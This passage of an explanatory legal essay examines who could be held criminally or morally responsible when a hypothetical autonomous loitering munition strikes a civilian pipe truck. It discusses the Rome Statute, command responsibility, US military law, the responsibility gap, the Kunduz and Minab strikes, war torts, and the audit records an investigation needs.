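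### Five people and one truck

| Person | What they knew | What they decided | What they could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, the munitions mistook 2 percent of other trucks for launchers | How close a match must be before a strike | Some false matches, by requiring a closer match |
| Play author | The target profile and the kinds of mission it was for | That a match was enough, without anyone looking at the picture | Unseen strikes, by requiring the operator's consent |
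| Legal reviewer | The test results and intended uses, but not this valley | That commanders could use the play | Its use near civilian traffic, by restricting it |
| Approver | The 05:30 imagery, the mission and whatever the summary said about errors | To use the play here, that morning | The whole attack, or the part of it near the road |
| Operator | Whatever the munitions' cameras showed, if pictures arrived | To start the play and not abort it | The whole play, while the link held |

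Small changes in the facts can greatly change who is to blame. If the developer's tests showed that the software misidentified pipes and the developer left this out of the manual, the developer bears much of the blame. If the manual contained a warning and a staff officer dropped it from the commander's summary, the staff officer is more to blame.

Contracts can also leave each side believing that the other has checked. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" in Maven, its targeting software. But two people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. A commander might assume that the munitions' manufacturer had tested them on pipe trucks, when the contract left that testing to the customer.

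The legal reviewer decides whether commanders may use the play at all, not whether a particular truck is a launcher. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* similarly distinguishes the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons from the duty to verify the target of a specific attack. According to the post, that duty covers every stage of targeting, including any where software classifies objects. The approver therefore cannot treat the reviewer's signature as verification.

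The approver was the last person who had both time to think and the ability to prevent the strike. The operator could still have prevented it, but only by ending the whole play, and may have had only 12 seconds to notice the pipes.

### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

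The approver meant to destroy launchers, so a prosecutor would have to rely on awareness. In the invented valley, about 21 percent of the munitions' declarations are wrong. If the play uses all four engagements and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one strike hits the wrong truck is about 61 percent (1 − 0.79⁴). On a market day, when 47 percent of declarations are wrong, it rises to about 92 percent. An approver who has seen these figures should expect a mistake. But knowing that a mistake is probable falls short of knowing that it "will" occur, and expecting a mistake somewhere in the valley is different from directing an attack at civilians.

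Lawyers disagree about whether knowingly taking such a risk is enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The accused, Stanislav Galić, had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites other support for this view, including the ICRC's study of customary law. She also quotes the jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a court could convict someone who shelled a town while taking "a high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians.

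The ICC has applied a stricter standard. In 2007 one of its pre-trial chambers read Article 30 as covering *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk, but a later chamber rejected that reading. According to *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025), the court confirmed the stricter approach in the Katanga case. An approver who knew that one match in five would be wrong might therefore be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard but not under the ICC's. Even under the tribunal's standard, the risk would have to be unjustifiable, and it would be easier to justify if the launchers were about to fire on a town.

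In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, found that in most cases where people and machines work together, even the looser standard, *dolus eventualis*, might not be enough to convict anyone of an indiscriminate attack. The institute's summary, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, attributes this partly to changes in the "cognitive environment" in which people make decisions. For example, an approver who trusts an official library may never think of pipe trucks, and people can't accept a risk that never occurred to them.

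Basing liability on what a commander knew could reward carelessness. A commander who opened the test results and went ahead knew about the false matches, which is evidence of recklessness, while one who signed without opening them can truthfully deny knowing. Bo offers a partial answer in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026). She accepts that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but says a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. On that view, not opening the test results could also be evidence against the commander who signed.

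A harder case for the law is an operator who clearly sees the pipes and the two people, has time to abort, and does nothing. Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes Bo's work on a similar case, in which a weapon set to attack tanks targets a bus full of civilians. Such cases are hard because criminal law often treats a failure to act as committing a crime only when the crime is defined by its result, such as a death. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks by their results, but the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of directing or launching one. The operator launched this attack at 06:40 without intending to hit civilians, and that intention might have formed only later, when the operator was just watching.

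### When a superior answers for others

Article 28 sets a lower mental standard for military commanders. In the text Public.Law reproduces, they are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" seems to fit an approver who never opened the test results. Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* adds that this failure must be gross and that, under the ICC's text, the crimes must result from it.

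But the doctrine holds a superior responsible for a crime someone else committed, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it cannot form an intention. An article from Rethinking SLIC warns that this lack of a guilty mind might prevent a court from convicting the commander. A commander who should have foreseen that a soldier would murder two truck drivers can go to prison, but Article 28 probably doesn't apply if a munition kills them because of a fault the commander should have known about.

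Legislators could close this gap with a law that directly punishes negligent approval of a weapon. This would fit the approver's fault better than treating munitions as subordinates, which is a poor analogy because Article 28 assumes that a commander can train, restrain and punish subordinates who make their own choices.

A superior can still be liable under command responsibility for the crimes of human subordinates. Suppose the play author deliberately loosened the profile so that the munitions would destroy a village's trucks. A superior of the author who knew about this and allowed it would be liable. The approver might not be, even if they should have noticed, because the author may work in a different command and the approver may have no power over them. Likewise, suppose an operator deliberately let munitions hit civilian trucks on earlier missions. If a court counted this as a crime,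 a commander who knew and kept that operator at the console could be liable for the next such strike. A commander who covered up the crime afterwards could also be liable for failing to report it.

Superiors outside the military chain are harder to hold liable. They must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that their subordinates were committing crimes, according to the provision quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. This standard could apply to a manager at the company that wrote the software, but merely failing to ask about test results would not be enough to meet it.

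The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* stresses that a commander can also break the law of war without committing a crime under the Rome Statute. An acquittal at the International Criminal Court would therefore not show that the approval was lawful.

### American military law

The United States signed the Rome Statute but never ratified it. The International Criminal Court can try Americans for crimes on the territory of a member state, but the US government rejects that power, so an American who approved a play would more likely face a court-martial.

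Courts-martial apply the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Kumar says does not define specific war crimes. Prosecutors charge ordinary offenses instead. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom she quotes, says that charging a targeting decision as murder or involuntary manslaughter is like forcing a square peg through a round hole. The US military generally takes "willfully" to mean intentionally, so recklessness alone would not be enough for an offense that requires willfulness. Under the Law of War Manual, poor military judgment does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions.

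A charge of dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the code would fit the careless approver better. *Minab revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, explains that the prosecutor would not have to prove intent to strike a civilian object, only that the accused had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Directive 3000.09 arguably creates such a duty by requiring appropriate care, but the defense would answer that the directive does not specify what care an approver must take. The case would be much easier to prove if a standing order required commanders to read the error rate and check the age of the imagery. Even so, a conviction for dereliction would hardly reflect the deaths of two people.

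### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described a more general form of the problem before militaries had weapons like the example munitions. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines may be unable to predict what the machines will do, and that it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot predict or control. He called the result a responsibility gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He considered whether to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmer may have disclosed the system's limits, and a sufficiently autonomous machine might make choices that neither the programmer nor the officer could control. Punishing a machine makes little sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

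*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that neither criminal law nor command responsibility would cover most cases of unlawful harm from autonomous weapons. It also argued that lawsuits would do little better, because governments and military contractors have broad protection from them. Jain (2021) similarly writes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* that no human may have the required guilty mind if an algorithm carries out the act or a person relies on one.

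The usual view is that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for its foreseeable risks. ITSS Verona, an international security research group, says the most plausible solution is to hold the combatant who deploys an autonomous weapon responsible, as with any other weapon. Khalil and Krishna Raj (2024) argue that responsibility could extend to everyone involved in the weapon's use.

The reply works well against Matthias in the example play, because the munitions do not learn in flight and their error rate is known. The approver can predict roughly how many trucks the munitions will mistake for launchers, though not which ones. Similarly, people would still blame a driver who sped past a school and hit a child, even though the driver couldn't have predicted which child would run out. The reply is weaker for a fault that tests missed, such as software that has learned to recognize trees instead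 of targets.

However, foreseeability supports moral blame more readily than criminal conviction. Under the ICC's standard, the approver's gamble falls outside the crime of attacking civilians, even if everyone agrees that it was wrong. Governments defined the crime this way, and they could narrow the gap by making reckless attacks an offense. If five people share the blame, nobody may have done enough for a court to punish, which is one reason the tracing condition requires a single person who understood the weapon and accepted responsibility.

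### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators may also blame somebody who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of a technical system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which people blamed operators and pilots for failures that design had also contributed to.

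The operator of the example play is in a similar position. The recording may show that the drainpipes were visible for 12 seconds and that the operator did not press the abort button. This looks like negligence to an investigator who can pause the video. But the operator could not veto a single strike without ending the whole play, may have been watching several other pictures, and might have been criticized for ending the play if the target had been a real launcher. The Army board drew much the same objection when it recommended reprimanding a Patriot director in 2003 for not aborting two missiles.

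An approver can also take the blame for other people's failures. If the summary left out the 2 percent error rate and headquarters allowed only five minutes for the decision, punishing only the commander who signed would protect the officials who set up that process.

None of this excuses an operator who was asleep or who ignored a family clearly visible on the screen. Investigators should judge the operator by what a competent person could have done with the same screen, controls and time. They could test this by showing the recording at normal speed to other trained operators, mixed with recordings of real launchers. If 18 out of 20 failed to stop the strike, the console or the play would probably be at fault. The case against the original operator would be much stronger if 18 stopped it, although volunteers who know they are being tested may be more alert than an operator on duty.

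### What the approver could have foreseen

A play that covers a larger area with more traffic makes it more likely that a munition will hit some civilian truck, but makes it harder for the approver to foresee which one. Suppose the commander extends the boundary to include a highway, which brings the number of other trucks to 1,000 but adds no launchers. At the same error rates, the munitions would make 20 false declarations and 4.5 correct ones, so about 82 percent would be wrong. The chance of at least one mistake in four strikes would be about 99.9 percent. A commander who knew this could hardly claim that a mistake was only a possibility. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was aware that civilian deaths would occur "in the ordinary course of events", although the defense would still say that the commander directed the attack at launchers.

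Whether the delay matters depends on where the truck was at 05:30. If it was already parked beside the building site in the imagery, the approver could have seen it, and the wait made no difference. If it drove in at 07:05, nobody could have seen it at 06:00, and the approver would be at fault only for failing to allow for morning traffic or for turning down a newer image. The case against the approver would be much stronger if a drone had been available to photograph the valley at 06:35. If the commander had no drone and the launchers were about to fire, relying on old imagery might have been reasonable.

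If the link is working, the approver can claim to have relied on the operator to catch mistakes, although a full abort with 12 seconds' warning is a weak safeguard. If the commander expected jamming and still let the munitions continue without a link, that claim fails for any strike after the link was lost, because the operator could no longer carry out the duty to cancel. The approver would then have to show that the risk of every possible strike was acceptable at 06:00.

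Each of these choices can also increase the risk from the others. Choosing a broad area, old imagery and no recall together is good evidence of recklessness, especially if a staff officer had warned about the combination. It is rarely evidence of intent, because a commander can take a terrible risk while hoping that the harm does not happen.

### Kunduz and Minab

Accountability can also fall short when people aim and fire every weapon. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had coordinates for a building they believed the Taliban held, but the coordinates led them to an open field. They then looked nearby for a building that fitted a description, in effect matching an object to a target profile without software, and chose the hospital.

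The military's investigation concluded that some personnel had failed to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It said the strikes were not war crimes because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", as Kumar quotes it. The military disciplined 16 people administratively, and nobody faced criminal charges. Kunduz shows that unlawful attacks could go without criminal convictions before autonomous weapons were involved. Defenders of plays can fairly point this out, but it is a poor reason to add more cases. Investigators could ask the gunship's crew why they chose the building, whereas the developers of the example munitions may be unable to explain a match.

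The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab raised the issue of recklessness at the approval stage. In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to ETV Bharat's *UN-Backed Experts Cite Possible US War Crimes In Iran Strikes* (2026). Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* reports that the mission faulted the United States for failing to update its intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective. The mission said this went beyond negligence because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

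On that reasoning, attacking without adequate verification can be a war crime even when nobody wanted to hit a school. But the finding is about the United States as a state, so it doesn't establish what any individual approver knew, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. Boothby (2026) takes a narrower view in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. He thinks the strike apparently breached the rules protecting civilians, but would amount to the crime of attacking civilians only if somebody intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge.

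The Pentagon has not published findings showing who approved what. The Straits Times reported in October that officials planned to withhold the report on the strike until at least after the November elections, and that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. Unnamed officials told reporters that the strike resulted from many small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. If the report confirms this, prosecutors may find it hard to build a case against any one person involved.

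### Remedies without a guilty person

The families of the two people in the truck may care more about getting an admission, an explanation and money than about which officer was at fault. International law already makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, so the families' claim doesn't depend on proving that any of the five people had a guilty mind. Kumar notes that a government owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, when it violates the laws of war.

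In practice, the families would struggle to get compensation. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits, and the families' own state may not take up the claim. The United States often makes *ex gratia* payments without admitting wrongdoing or aiming to provide full compensation. After the Kunduz strike, it paid about $6,000 for each person killed. If a mistaken strike was reasonable and therefore lawful, the state that carried it out has no duty to pay.

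Discipline is easier to impose than criminal punishment because superiors can act on evidence too weak for a conviction. A reprimand or loss of command can end an officer's career. But the people who decide on discipline may have approved the same procedures, and the public may never learn the result.

Disciplining individuals also tends to miss faults in the organization. *Mistakes in War* (2024), by Yale law professor Oona Hathaway and journalist Azmat Khan, examines American investigations of civilian casualties. According to Kumar's summary, it argues that so-called mistakes often result from identifiable and predictable failures in the system. In the truck case, such a failure might be a library that never shows commanders its error rates, and replacing the approver would not fix it.

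The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for "war torts", borrowing from the civil law that compensates people for injuries. She compared autonomous weapons to other dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, for which the law may require payment even from someone who took every care. States would be liable for serious violations of the law of war by these weapons even if no individual was found guilty. In 2022 she broadened the idea to cover civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, with or without autonomous weapons.

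Under the broader version of war torts, the families would receive compensation once they showed that the play had killed their relatives. The armed force would also have a reason to tighten its target profile, because every false match would cost money. However, no such system exists, and the states most likely to pay would have to agree to create it. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary cost of using a careless play. War torts would therefore work best alongside criminal law and discipline, which can punish a person for choices that having to pay compensation doesn't deter.

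### The records an investigation needs

Investigators can't assign responsibility for the truck without knowing what each person saw and did. The signs of real judgment that inspectors look for in an approval would also be evidence in a criminal case. Records would have to cover at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish in the truck case |
|---|---|
| Play version | Whether the munitions ran the play that the legal reviewer had cleared |
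| Settings | Who put the road inside the boundary, and who chose to let the munitions continue without a link |
| Evidence shown | Whether the commander saw the 2 percent error rate and the age of the imagery |
| Approval | Who approved the play, when, and with what reasons or objections |
| Changes | Whether anyone altered the play after 06:00, and with whose authority |
| Sensor data | What the truck looked like to the munition, and how closely it matched the profile |
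| Aborts | When the operator received each picture, and whether anyone pressed the button or the command failed |

The record of evidence shown must contain the summary exactly as the commander saw it. A warning stored in another database proves that somebody in the organization knew about a danger, but not that the commander did. The record should also include information the commander could have opened but didn't, to help distinguish a commander who couldn't have known about a danger from one who neglected to check.

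Investigators also have to be able to trust the records. A unit that fears prosecution may edit them, so the system should immediately copy them to an office outside the chain of command. The Asser Institute mentions audit trails built on blockchain, which makes later changes easy to detect. This would reveal that somebody moved a boundary after the strike, but not that somebody entered a false statement before it. Security classification may also prevent families and foreign courts from ever seeing the records, even if they are perfect.

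The sensor data is the hardest record to keep, because a loitering munition is destroyed in the strike along with anything stored on board. The munition has to transmit its pictures and match scores before impact. If jamming cuts the link at 07:05 and the munition hits a truck at 07:12, nobody can stop the strike after the link is cut, and no record may survive of why it hit that truck. Designers could have each munition pass its data to the others over a short-range link and have one of them return with the recordings.
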